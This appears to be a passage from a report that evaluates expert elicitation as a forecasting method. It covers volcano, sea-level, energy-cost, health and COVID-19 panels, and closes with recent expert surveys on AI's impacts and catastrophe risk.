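At Campi Flegrei, a large volcanic crater in the Naples metropolitan area, a model turns monitoring readings into probabilities, so experts do not estimate a new probability each month. A panel of volcanologists agreed in advance on which readings count as abnormal and how much each should matter. *Forecasting the evolution of the current unrest of Campi Flegrei* (Ferrara, Selva and colleagues, 2025) applied the rules from the panel's sixth elicitation, held in 2015, to the unrest that began in 2005. The chance that shallow magma was driving the unrest was not negligible, but the monthly probability of an eruption stayed roughly constant throughout.

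The unrest at Campi Flegrei continues. In early November 2026 the ground was rising by about 10 mm a month, and Osservatorio Vesuviano's *Campi Flegrei Bollettino Settimanale* (2026), the official weekly bulletin, reported no sign of significant change in the short term. Twenty years without an eruption is some evidence against a high forecast, but it cannot distinguish between two low ones. If the chance of an eruption had been 1% every month, there would have been only a 9% chance of going 20 years without one. If it had been 0.1%, there would have been a 79% chance.

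Fixing the rules in advance makes the forecasts consistent and lets anyone trace a change in them to a particular reading. But the model can use only the signals the experts thought of in 2015.

New Zealand scientists use a model alongside expert judgment. Whakaari has had no monitoring equipment on the island since 2022, and Earth Sciences New Zealand's *New tool can forecast eruptions when volcano data goes offline* (2025) describes a model that can work from gas measurements alone. With all the data, the model would have shown a raised chance of eruption days to weeks before each of the three explosive eruptions between 2013 and 2019. Without on-island sensors, it would have done so for two of them. These tests used past eruptions, so the model has not yet been shown to forecast a new one.

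### Why volcanoes suit elicitation

Volcanologists soon find out whether their forecasts were right. GNS could check a forecast after a day or a month, and the Montserrat committee after a year. They also ask nearly the same questions repeatedly. The Montserrat scientists kept the same method from 1997 so that officials could compare one assessment with the next, and this repetition made it possible to score 110 forecasts.

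Volcanic outcomes are mostly easy to observe, but the questions still need careful wording. Whakaari often vents steam, so to exclude minor activity, GNS asked about eruptions that would affect the area beyond the vent.

Experts also see the same earthquake, gas and ground-movement data, and can say beforehand how new readings would change their minds. For example, Aspinall's network of linked probabilities for Montserrat gave a 23% chance that the eruption would restart when no readings were entered. The chance rose to 42% if the ground was swelling from deep below and the volcano was giving off a lot of gas, and to 63% if there were also low-frequency earthquakes.

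These advantages disappear for the largest eruptions. In 1997 the Montserrat scientists had to judge the chance of an explosion 100 times as intense as any so far in the crisis. They had no evidence of one on the island in about 30,000 years, so they relied on theory and the records of bigger volcanoes. They thought it very unlikely but would not call it impossible. The later scores don't test whether their estimate was right.

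Short-term AI forecasts, such as those about benchmark scores, have most of the advantages of ordinary volcano forecasts, but forecasts of AI's effects in 2050 have almost none, partly because experts disagree about which of today's measurements are relevant to those effects.

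## How well has expert elicitation done in climate science and energy?

Climate scientists have used the volcanologists' methods on questions that will take most of a century to resolve, such as how much melting ice in Greenland and Antarctica will raise sea level by 2100. Computer models handle this question poorly, because a glacier can speed up abruptly when warm water erodes the floating ice that holds it back, and good measurements of whole ice sheets began only in 1992. Researchers can already compare past forecasts of energy costs with what happened.

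### Two panels on the ice sheets

Willy Aspinall, who ran the Montserrat panels, worked with the glaciologist Jonathan Bamber on the first study, *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise* (Bamber and Aspinall, 2013). They invited 26 leading experts in 2010, and 14 replied. Thirteen of the 14 answered the same questions again in 2012. The experts gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for how fast the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets would each be raising sea level in 2100.

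Bamber and Aspinall weighted the experts using the classical model, but with only four seed questions, fewer than they say they would have liked. One asked how much ice Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps had gained or lost in 2009–10. With four questions, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 70% of the time would still have a 24% chance of capturing all four true values.

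To turn rates into a total, they assumed that the rate would increase in a straight line from 0.9 mm a year in the previous decade to the panel's figure for 2100. The median figure of 5.4 mm a year gives a total rise of 29 cm between 2010 and 2100, and the 95th percentile for the total is 84 cm. The experts assumed a world about 3.5 °C warmer than before industrialisation.

The second study, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019), was more thorough. It drew on two-day workshops in the United States and Britain, where 22 experts answered 16 seed questions. The organisers fixed the warming in advance so that disagreement about the climate would not affect the estimates for the ice. With 2 °C of warming by 2100, the weighted panel's median for the ice sheets' contribution was 26 cm and its 95th percentile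 was 81 cm. With 5 °C, the figures were 51 cm and 178 cm. The 95th percentile for total sea-level rise in the 5 °C scenario is above two metres once the expansion of warmer seawater and the melting of smaller glaciers are included.

Experts estimated three processes for each ice sheet: snow accumulating, meltwater running off and ice flowing into the sea. Adding up the nine 95th percentiles would overstate the total's 95th percentile, because it assumes that every extreme happens together. For 2300 with 5 °C of warming, the three ice sheets' separate 95th percentiles add up to 12.1 metres, but the 95th percentile of the total is 9.7 metres. It would be 8.2 metres if the ice sheets were independent. To estimate how strongly the extremes were linked, the organisers asked questions such as how likely Greenland's runoff would be to exceed the expert's 95th percentile if its ice flow had done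 so. Allowing for these links raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

Even specialists can misread the questions. According to the supplement by Bamber and colleagues, the analysts left out one expert who had misunderstood the baseline and another who had defined the three processes differently. They also found that four of the 22 experts had estimated all the ice flowing into the sea, although only ice above the level at which it would float raises sea level. One of the four had a large weight, so the analysts used an ice-sheet model to correct that expert's Antarctic answers.

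### What the weights changed

The remaining 20 experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.52 down to about one in 70 million. Eight scored above the cutoff of 0.01 and received weight, with 58% going to the best two. An optimised cutoff would have kept only those two. The team chose the lower cutoff to represent more people, which reduced the pool's combined score on the seed questions only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.48.

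The table gives the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 in centimetres, before adding 7.6 cm for the continuation of the 2000–2010 trend. The last two rows treat the ice sheets and the processes within them as unrelated, so those rows can be compared with each other but not with the first two.

| Experts counted | Weights | 2 °C, median | 2 °C, 95th percentile | 5 °C, median | 5 °C, 95th percentile |
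|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight above the cutoff | Performance | 18 | 73 | 43 | 170 |
| The same eight | Equal | 17 | 75 | 46 | 179 |
| Best two | Performance | 24 | 64 | 51 | 130 |
| All 20 | Equal | 31 | 78 | 81 | 177 |

Among the eight experts who passed, changing the weights hardly affects the estimate. Leaving experts out affects it much more, since the median for 5 °C of warming is 81 cm with all 20 experts and 51 cm with the best two. An earlier trial with nine experts, which assumed 3 °C of warming, gave 58 cm with equal weights and 31 cm with performance weights.

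It is unclear which answer a coastal planner should prefer. An expert can score badly on the seed questions by giving ranges that are too narrow, but that is little evidence about whether the same expert's median for 2100 is too high. The weighted pool did better on the seed questions, with a calibration score of 0.63 against 0.13 for all 20 experts weighted equally, but the weights came from those same questions.

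### The dispute over the 84 centimetres

De Vries and van de Wal (2015) objected to the first study's high-end figure in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*. The experts had not been asked for the total rise by 2100, only for three percentiles of the rate at which each ice sheet would contribute. Bamber and Aspinall chose to fit these percentiles with a log-normal curve, which is skewed and needs a lowest possible value that no expert had supplied. When de Vries and van de Wal chose that value so that the curve fitted the weighted percentiles exactly, the 95th percentile for the total rose from 84 cm to 117 cm. Another defensible choice gave 70 cm.

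De Vries and van de Wal also thought that a single weighted figure hid how little the experts agreed about the worst cases. The high estimates for Antarctica came from a few experts who gave large numbers and happened to have large weights. De Vries and van de Wal instead weighted everyone equally, built a distribution of answers for each percentile and used its median. Their 95th percentile was 53 cm, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 38 cm to 77 cm.

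Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, replied that this procedure amounts to averaging the experts' quantiles, which had done badly on the seed questions of other panels. They also corrected their critics' claim that the weights depended partly on how the experts rated themselves.

De Vries and van de Wal (2016), in *Response to commentary by J. L. Bamber, W. P. Aspinall*, largely accepted the point about averaging but not the rest. They wrote that only five of the 13 experts had more than negligible weight, and that they could not reproduce the published averages from the published data. They also asked why the survey had not included a question about the total, which would have tested the analysts' assumptions directly.

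Each side was right about a different step. Quantile averaging tends to produce ranges that are too narrow, so 53 cm is probably too low as a 95th percentile for what these experts believed. But the gap between 70 cm and 117 cm came from different assumptions about how the rate would change over the century, and seed-question data could not settle which was right. In the 2019 study, the experts instead estimated each process's total contribution by a given date. This avoided part of the problem, because the analysts no longer had to guess how the rate would change.

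### How the IPCC used the results

In 2013, the fifth report of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, focused on a "likely" range, meaning one with at least a 66% chance of containing the true value. In a University of Bristol statement about the 2019 study, Aspinall called this focus potentially misleading, because people planning sea defences also need to know about unlikely outcomes.

The sixth report, in 2021, drew on the 2019 elicitation but kept it apart from the main projections. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* reports that, for a scenario with high emissions, the IPCC projected a rise of 0.68 metres by 2100, with a likely range of 0.55 to 0.90 metres, from processes that scientists can model with medium confidence. For very high emissions, the IPCC added a projection that includes low-confidence processes, based partly on the elicitation and a model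 of collapsing ice cliffs. Its 83rd percentile is 1.61 metres. Planners can therefore see the experts' worst cases without mistaking them for the central forecast.

None of these figures for 2100 has resolved, so the ice-sheet studies cannot show whether elicitation predicts sea level accurately.

### Energy costs

Between 2007 and 2016, researchers repeatedly asked specialists what solar panels, wind turbines and other energy technologies would cost in future. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared such forecasts with actual 2019 costs for the six technologies that had both. They also made forecasts with simple trend models, using only data available at the time.

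The models are based on two regularities. Wright's law holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If that percentage is 20%, three doublings cut the cost to about 51% of its starting level (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The general form of Moore's law holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law forecast best.

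The trend models were more accurate than the experts. Their ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often, and their medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. Both the experts and the models overestimated costs for five of the six, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a statement from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre that worked on the comparison.

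Six technologies are a small sample, and the forecasts looked no more than ten years ahead. The technologies are also not independent, because the same government policies and investors pushed several of them forward together, so it would be fair to count the five surprises as one big one. But the experts' ranges were too narrow to allow for a surprise of that size, and their ranges for 2030 are still generally narrower than the models'.

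Wind experts underestimated how fast costs would fall. In a 2015 survey, they gave a median forecast and a low-cost forecast, and thought there was only a 10% chance that costs would be lower than the second. Onshore wind costs then fell by 28% to 36% between 2014 and 2019, more than in the typical expert's low-cost forecast. Offshore costs fell by 28% to 49%, also much more than the panel expected. Cheaper finance and materials, which the organisers had told the experts to ignore, explain only a little of the gap. Competitive auctions pushed prices down, and turbines got bigger faster than the panel had predicted. In five years, onshore turbines in the US achieved 44% of the capacity growth that the experts expected over 16 years.

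Trend models would also have underestimated the fall in onshore wind costs. Costs had historically fallen by 10% to 20% for each doubling of capacity, but from 2014 to 2019 they fell by 35% to 46%. Offshore wind costs had been rising, so the historical trend was misleading. The experts correctly expected those costs to fall, though they underestimated by how much. Trend models therefore do better on average across technologies, but experts can add something where the past is a bad guide.

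The most accurate forecasters in the wind panel gave lower cost estimates and left a wider gap between their median and low forecasts. Specialists the organisers had identified in advance as leaders were more accurate on offshore wind, while people with broad knowledge of the industry were more accurate on onshore wind. The type of organisation a forecaster worked for made no measurable difference.

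When the organisers repeated the survey in 2020 with 140 experts, the forecasts of costs in 2050 were about half what they had been in 2015. Nearly all of that change came from the lower starting point, because the experts expected roughly the same percentage fall as before. That expectation is reasonable if auctions gave costs a one-off push downwards, but otherwise the experts were repeating their earlier mistake.

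Social pressure may make experts too cautious when they forecast how far costs will fall. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast. Gambhir also warned that costs could stop falling, and solar prices did rise in early 2021 when the raw material became scarce. But *Clean technology cost projections*, from 2025, cites recent work in which many projections were still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

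Experts may do better if they rate a technology's characteristics instead of forecasting its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method of this kind that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. Experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising, and analysts use data on older technologies to convert the ratings into a rate of cost decline. For onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs. This is a weaker test than a real forecast because the researchers already knew how those three had turned out. But the method asks experts about things they have seen and uses data for the extrapolation.

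### Economists and natural scientists on climate damage

Experts from different fields can disagree far more than experts within one field. In 1994 the economist William Nordhaus published a survey in *American Scientist* that asked 19 people, including economists, other social scientists and natural scientists, how much global warming would reduce the world's output. For 3 °C of warming by 2090, their estimates of the loss ranged from zero to 21%, with a median of 1.9% and a mean of 3.6%. The natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times as high as those of the mainstream economists.

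The experts all assumed the same temperatures, so the gap between economists and natural scientists cannot come from different climate forecasts. It probably reflects what each field pays attention to. Economists tended to reason that most output in rich countries comes from offices and factories, which weather hardly affects, whereas natural scientists thought about ecosystems and about shocks that no economy has yet experienced. The mean of 3.6% describes neither group, and the climate researcher David Keith argued in 1996 that it is seldom appropriate to combine the judgments of experts who disagree like this. Economists and AI specialists disagree about economic growth in a similar way when both assume rapid AI progress.

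The ratio is shaky because it comes from a handful of people in each field. Later, much larger surveys suggest that economists have become more worried. In 2015 Peter Howard and Derek Sylvan of New York University surveyed economists who had published on climate change, and 365 replied. For 3 °C of warming by 2090, the respondents' mean estimate was a loss of about 10% of output, nearly three times the mean of Nordhaus's mixed panel. They put the chance of losing a quarter of output or more at over 20%. In a second survey of 738 economists in 2021, the median respondent expected losses of about 5% of world output by 2075 if warming continued at its current pace.

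These surveys show that the economists' view in 1994 was not a fixed feature of the discipline. They did not follow the same people, so they do not show that individual economists changed their minds. Most of the economists invited did not reply, and those who did may be more concerned about the climate than those who did not. The damage in 2090 is not yet known, so nobody can say which field's estimates were closer.

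### Testing forecasts before they come due

One way to check an unresolved forecast is to examine the experts' reasons. The organisers of the 2018 ice-sheet elicitation asked all 22 experts whether natural variability or outside forces, mainly human-caused warming, were behind the ice loss of recent decades. On average, the experts attributed 87% of Greenland's loss to outside forces. They were almost evenly split on West Antarctica, where four attributed the loss entirely to natural variability and four entirely to outside forces. Readers can see from these answers where the experts disagree and which measurements might reduce the disagreement. In *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) later identified the floating ice shelves as the main source of uncertainty about how Antarctic ice will move this century.

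Organisers can also check whether an expert's answers are coherent. De Vries and van de Wal wanted a question about total sea-level rise alongside those about each ice sheet, because an expert's estimates for the parts should add up to their estimate for the whole. Another check is to run two panels separately and compare their results. In 2018, the American panel's weighted median for 2100 with 5 °C of warming was 44 cm and the European panel's was 42 cm. With 2 °C, they were 19 cm and 11 cm. The agreement in the hotter case is encouraging, but the two panels had read the same literature, and only two of the eight Europeans had passed the calibration cutoff.

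Analysts can also check forecasts against existing evidence. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet* combined expert estimates with a physical model, then added evidence from past climates and modern instruments. The added evidence changed the 90% range for Antarctica's contribution to sea level rise by 2100 only slightly, from 14–55 cm to 15–55 cm. The experts' views were consistent with this evidence, but it constrained projections for 2100 so little that it could hardly have contradicted them.

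Repeating a survey shows whether the experts' answers are considered or improvised. When Bamber and Aspinall's panel answered again after two years, the two pooled forecasts had a correlation of 0.988, but the 95th percentile for West Antarctica rose from 10.5 to 16.9 mm a year. The weighted probability that recent ice loss was a long-term trend also rose, from 34% to 50%, while the equally weighted probability stayed at about 60%. Because so few experts hold most of the weight, the weighted result can shift when one or two of them change their minds.

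Stable forecasts are not necessarily accurate. In 2020, the wind experts predicted much the same percentage fall in costs as they had predicted in 2015, although by then they had seen the first forecast turn out wrong.

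## How well has expert elicitation done in health?

Health researchers have asked experts to estimate quantities that nobody can measure directly, such as the share of infections that come from food, and to forecast quantities that could be checked within weeks, such as the number of COVID-19 cases. The COVID-19 forecasts are the most relevant to AI, because experts made them at the start of a fast-growing process that was new to all of them.

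### How much disease comes from food

Someone with norovirus may have caught it from food, water or another person, and doctors rarely find out which. In 2007 the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a group to estimate how much disease food causes worldwide. The group needed to know what share of cases of 18 infections, and of lead poisoning, came from food in each of 14 regions. Few countries had data, so in 2013 and 2014 the group asked experts to estimate these shares, using Cooke's classical model.

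*World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* (Hald, Aspinall and colleagues, 2016) describes an elicitation whose organisers contacted 299 people, enrolled 100 and got usable answers from 72, all unpaid. They did not select on publications alone, because that would have excluded many public-health workers in poorer countries. Each infection had a panel of 6 to 15 people, and many experts sat on several panels.

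The seed questions covered several fields. In one, experts estimated how many confirmed cases of campylobacteriosis, a bacterial gut infection, the EU would report per 100,000 people for 2012. In another, they estimated what share of its vegetables the most import-dependent region had imported in 2010. For the target questions, experts divided all cases of a disease among food, water, soil, animals and other routes. They classified cases by the last step before infection, so norovirus from a salad washed in dirty water was foodborne.

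Only four of the 72 experts (under 6%) had a calibration score above 0.05, compared with 29% in earlier studies that used the classical model. In *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016) attribute the gap to the conditions. Newly trained interviewers questioned the experts remotely, in five languages, and none of the experts had done anything similar before. The range of the seed questions may also have played a part, since a specialist in parasites may know little about vegetable imports.

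The experts who gave the narrowest ranges tended to be the worst calibrated. The rank correlation between information (how narrow an expert's ranges were) and calibration was −0.40, and the least accurate experts accounted for most of this correlation. Weighting experts by their confidence would therefore have made the results worse.

Equal weighting raised the panels' calibration to an acceptable level but made their ranges much wider. The average information score was 1.56 for individual experts, 0.51 for the equal-weight pools and 1.14 for the performance-weighted pools. Only one of the 112 performance-weighted pools, for lead, had a calibration score below 0.05 (0.045).

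This is still a weak result for performance weighting, which had the better combined score in 69% of the 112 pools according to Aspinall and colleagues, and in 62% according to Hald and colleagues, compared with 97% in the earlier studies. Even this comparison favours performance weights, because it did not test them on new questions, which the organisers considered impracticable.

Nobody can check the answers to the target questions. Hald and colleagues compared the experts' answers with six national studies, but four of those were also expert elicitations. The estimates agreed fairly well for salmonella and badly for hepatitis A. Four national studies put food's share of hepatitis A cases between 6% and 12%, while the WHO median for the richest parts of Europe, the Americas and the Western Pacific was 42%. Three of the six experts on the hepatitis A panel gave answers in line with the national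 studies, and the other three gave much higher ones. That median probably describes neither group, and the range for Europe, 2% to 75%, is a better summary of what the panel knew.

The wording of the question may also have affected the answers. Experts asked to divide cases among every possible route may give food a smaller share than experts asked only about food.

WHO used the shares in its estimate that food caused 600 million cases of disease in 2010 (Havelaar, Kirk and colleagues, 2015, *World Health Organization Global Estimates and Regional Comparisons*). Sapp, Amaya and colleagues (2022) later applied the same method to Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Rwanda in *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types*.

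### Antibiotic resistance in Europe

Simple projections of antibiotic resistance have a poor record. One study used data from 2001 to 2007 to forecast how often the gut bacterium *E. coli* would resist a common class of antibiotics in 2013. Resistance turned out lower than forecast in 17 of 18 European countries, and in 11 of them it fell below the study's 95% range. The study assumed that doctors would keep prescribing antibiotics at the same rate.

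*Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* (Colson, Megiddo and colleagues, 2019) cites that failure as a reason to ask experts. In late 2016 the researchers interviewed specialists in France, Italy, Spain and the UK about nine combinations of bacterium and antibiotic. The experts answered 10 seed questions based on European surveillance data, then gave ranges for resistance in 2018, 2021 and 2026. The researchers also fitted standard statistical models to the surveillance data, which had at most 16 yearly figures for each combination.

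Few experts were well calibrated. One in France, one in Italy, two in the UK and none in Spain had calibration scores above 0.05, so weighting could not fix the Spanish panel's forecast. In France and Italy a single expert received all the weight, so each of those forecasts is one person's opinion.

The statistical models often disagreed with one another as much as with the experts. *Klebsiella pneumoniae* is a common cause of hospital infections. In Italy, the share of samples resistant to carbapenems, a group of last-resort antibiotics, jumped from 1.3% in 2009 to 26.7% in 2011. A model that extended the trend put resistance in 2026 between 98.7% and 99.9%, while a model without a trend gave a range from 1% to 99%. The first range is implausibly narrow, and the second is too wide to be of much use. The experts expected hospitals to respond to the jump, so they thought resistance might level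 off, but they did not rule out further increases.

The experts forecast more carbapenem resistance in *E. coli* than the models did. Resistance was below 1% in all four countries, and the models for the UK, France and Spain forecast that it would still be below 1% in 2026. The experts thought there was at least a 50% chance that it would exceed 1%, because doctors were prescribing more carbapenems. Colson (2018), a conference abstract with the same title, gives a median forecast of 1% for France, with a 90% range of 0.1% to 8%.

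Colson and colleagues recommended scoring the forecasts once later data were available. The 2024 country summaries from ECDC, the EU's disease-control agency, allow a rough check two years before the last forecast date. The experts in France and Spain had expected resistance to stay below 50% for five high-priority combinations. For three of the five, including the hospital infection MRSA, they were right as of 2024, but this was an easy test because no country in the region was above 50%.

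For the *E. coli* forecast, regional data show that 0.3% of samples resisted carbapenems in 2024, after weighting countries by population. France, Italy and Spain have nearly two-fifths of the region's population, so if all three had passed 1%, the average would have been at least 0.38%, which rounds to 0.4%. At least one of them had therefore not passed 1% by then. The UK forecasts need a different source because ECDC stopped collecting British data in 2020.

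### COVID-19: experts against the public

In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, 2021) asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public four questions about the state of the pandemic at the end of the year. Respondents gave a best guess and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

| Question | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts whose range contained it | Public whose range contained it |
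|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

The experts were more accurate than members of the public on every question, but their ranges contained only 1.8 of the four outcomes on average, when they should have contained three. Members of the public who scored best on a numeracy test did better than the rest but worse than the experts.

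The public's forecasts of deaths were nearly as accurate as the experts', but partly by luck. The typical member of the public greatly overestimated how deadly the virus was and greatly underestimated how many people it had infected, and the two errors partly cancelled out. Comparing only the death forecasts would therefore miss how little the public understood about the disease.

The study has limits. Only the death toll is a count, while the other three outcomes are estimates that rely on modelling by Imperial College London. The researchers recruited the experts through social media. Nearly half were statisticians, 19 were epidemiologists and one was a virologist. The researchers also asked for the best guess before the range, which probably made the ranges narrower.

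### COVID-19: a weekly panel in the United States

McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed experts in infectious disease modelling every week from mid-February to mid-May 2020 and combined their forecasts in an equal-weight linear pool. Forty-one people took part, usually 15 to 22 each week.

Each week the panel forecast the number of confirmed US cases by Sunday. In the first four weeks, its median forecast was too low by 51% on average. A modest error about the growth rate can cause a miss that large. If cases double every three days and an expert assumes five, the forecast will be 48% too low after one week and 73% too low after two. Confirmed cases also depended on how many tests were available, which changed quickly.

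In the remaining nine weeks the average error was only 2.5%, but some forecasts missed by a lot, and those that were too high cancelled out others that were too low. In the fifth survey, in mid-March, the panel's 80% range for the following Sunday was 7,061 to 24,180 cases, but the count was 33,404. Recchia and colleagues note that the count for the Sunday after that, 139,061, exceeded the highest estimates of 15 of the 18 experts.

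The panel's wider 90% ranges contained the outcome in all 13 weeks. McAndrew and Reich suggest these ranges were perhaps too wide, but if the weeks were independent, accurate 90% ranges would contain all 13 outcomes about a quarter of the time. They credit the later improvement to feedback that experts received from 9 March. Slower growth from April would also have made the forecasts easier.

Pooling the experts' forecasts helped a great deal. In the first five weeks, the typical expert's forecast of cases was worse than a benchmark that spread probability evenly between the panel's lowest and highest estimates. But the pooled forecast ranked in the better half of forecasts on 36 of 44 questions. Weighting experts by past performance did not improve the pooled forecast significantly, because experts who did well in one survey did not reliably do well in the next.

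The panel did better on the final death toll than on the next week's cases. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, it gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. The count was about 337,000. The panel's median forecasts, which ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000, were always too low. They were still closer than a computer model that the federal government used in late March, which forecast 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

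Experts and models could also make the same mistake. When McAndrew and Reich asked what share of infections the US had detected, the panel's answers, between 6% and 16%, agreed with the models of the time. Most models fitted a year later implied that there had been hundreds of times more infections in early March than the panel or the early models had estimated. Many panellists had probably read the early models, so their agreement was little evidence that those models were right.

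The panel also made conditional forecasts, which are harder to score. For Texas, it forecast 1,358 cases a day in mid-June if the state kept loosening restrictions and 825 if it did not. Texas loosened them and had nearly 1,800, which was closer to the first forecast. For Georgia, the panel forecast 1,044 if the state loosened restrictions and 487 if it did not, and the state had about 600. McAndrew and Reich count the second forecast as a success because Georgia extended its stay-at-home order for people at high risk. If Georgia's policy counts as loosening, the relevant forecast was 1,044, which was about 75% too high.

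### Experts at the start of an epidemic

Experts do not always underestimate new threats. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of forecasts made during the 2014 Ebola outbreak, in which only 37% of predictions came within 50% of the actual death toll. Many were too high, and four of the seven "best case" scenarios were worse than what happened. People and governments change their behaviour when an epidemic frightens them, and forecasters have to guess how much. Experts were overconfident about both Ebola and COVID-19, whether their forecasts were too high or too low. Published forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low, as the early COVID-19 forecasts were, but the Ebola forecasts are a reason not to adjust AI forecasts upward automatically.

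Experience in forecasting may partly make up for a lack of expertise. In early May 2020 the US panel's median forecast for deaths that year was 256,000, with an 80% range of 118,000 to 1.2 million. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a median of 197,000 and a range of 120,000 to 460,000. The experts' median was closer to the outcome, but the amateurs' range was much narrower and still contained it.

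Once there are enough data, whether people or models forecast better depends on what is being forecast. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025) summarises three comparisons of the two, one on influenza and two on COVID-19. People tended to forecast cases better, but in the two COVID-19 studies a combination of models forecast deaths better. Deaths follow cases by a few weeks, so a model can forecast them largely from cases already reported, whereas forecasting cases requires judging how the public will behave.

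### Official guidance and the dispute over weights

Health bodies have published guidance on elicitation, but they do not agree on how to weight experts. The European Food Safety Authority's 2014 guidance describes three protocols: the Sheffield method, Cooke's method and Delphi. Only Cooke's method weights experts by testing them. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour* (2024), which advises people who build economic models of public health, names the same three as leading protocols.

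In Britain, Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) developed standard methods for eliciting expert judgments to inform decisions such as whether the health service should pay for a new drug, published as *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*. *Using Expert Elicitation to Adjust Published Intervention Effects*, which applied their protocol to the treatment of low blood sugar, describes it as a guide to the choices at each step, not a single method.

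The difference is partly because seed questions are easier to write in some fields than in others. Food-safety agencies publish new surveillance figures every year, which can be used to write seed questions. Drug assessors usually want to know how many patients will be alive long after a trial ends. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment* (2025) explains that clinicians either estimate survival at a given date or pick the most plausible of several curves. For a new drug, there are no long-term results to test the clinicians on, and results for older drugs may be a poor substitute.

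WHO chose the classical model mainly because it wanted to test the experts' judgments against data, but also because it could not bring 72 people from around the world together for the discussions that the Sheffield method requires.

It is still unclear how well expert elicitation has done in health. Soares, Sharples and colleagues (2018), in *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, found only limited research to support any choice of method, so guidance writers have had to rely on principle and convenience.

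## What have expert panels and AI forecasters said about AI's impacts?

Two recent studies have asked hundreds of experts about AI's impacts, and both weighted every expert equally. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel every month, while an MIT-led team ran a three-round Delphi study. Their best-known figures for an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of more than 30, largely because the two studies define catastrophe differently.

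### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered in August and September 2025. The experts were 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people working in industry. Fifty-eight superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the same questions.

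Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing, and Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They also found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Consulting a single expert, even one who fully reported their uncertainty, would therefore reveal only about half of the variation.

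Wave 8, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. Panellists assigned probabilities to levels on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where credit cards are level 7, electricity level 8, agriculture level 9 and the rise of humans level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts on average gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Some individual forecasts changed more, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one level.

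Superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than experts did, with a median of 2047 against 2050. Wave 8 also included a question about AI progress by the end of 2026. It used a measure from the evaluation group METR, the length of the longest software task that an AI completes 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours, so more than four-fifths of the forecast rise had already happened.

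In Wave 9, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about catastrophe, which it defined as more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years. The median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. The institute also asked for forecasts that assumed slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, or rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The median forecast for 2030 was 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. For 2100, the medians were 2% and 10%.

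Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would happen and frighten governments into acting before a tenth of humanity had died.

### The MIT Delphi study

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, ranging from toxic content to AI-assisted weapons. To qualify, experts needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. The team invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's nomination, and 163 of them took part. The other participants came through a public sign-up form and professional networks. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 people rated AI's lack of transparency but only 34 rated environmental harm.

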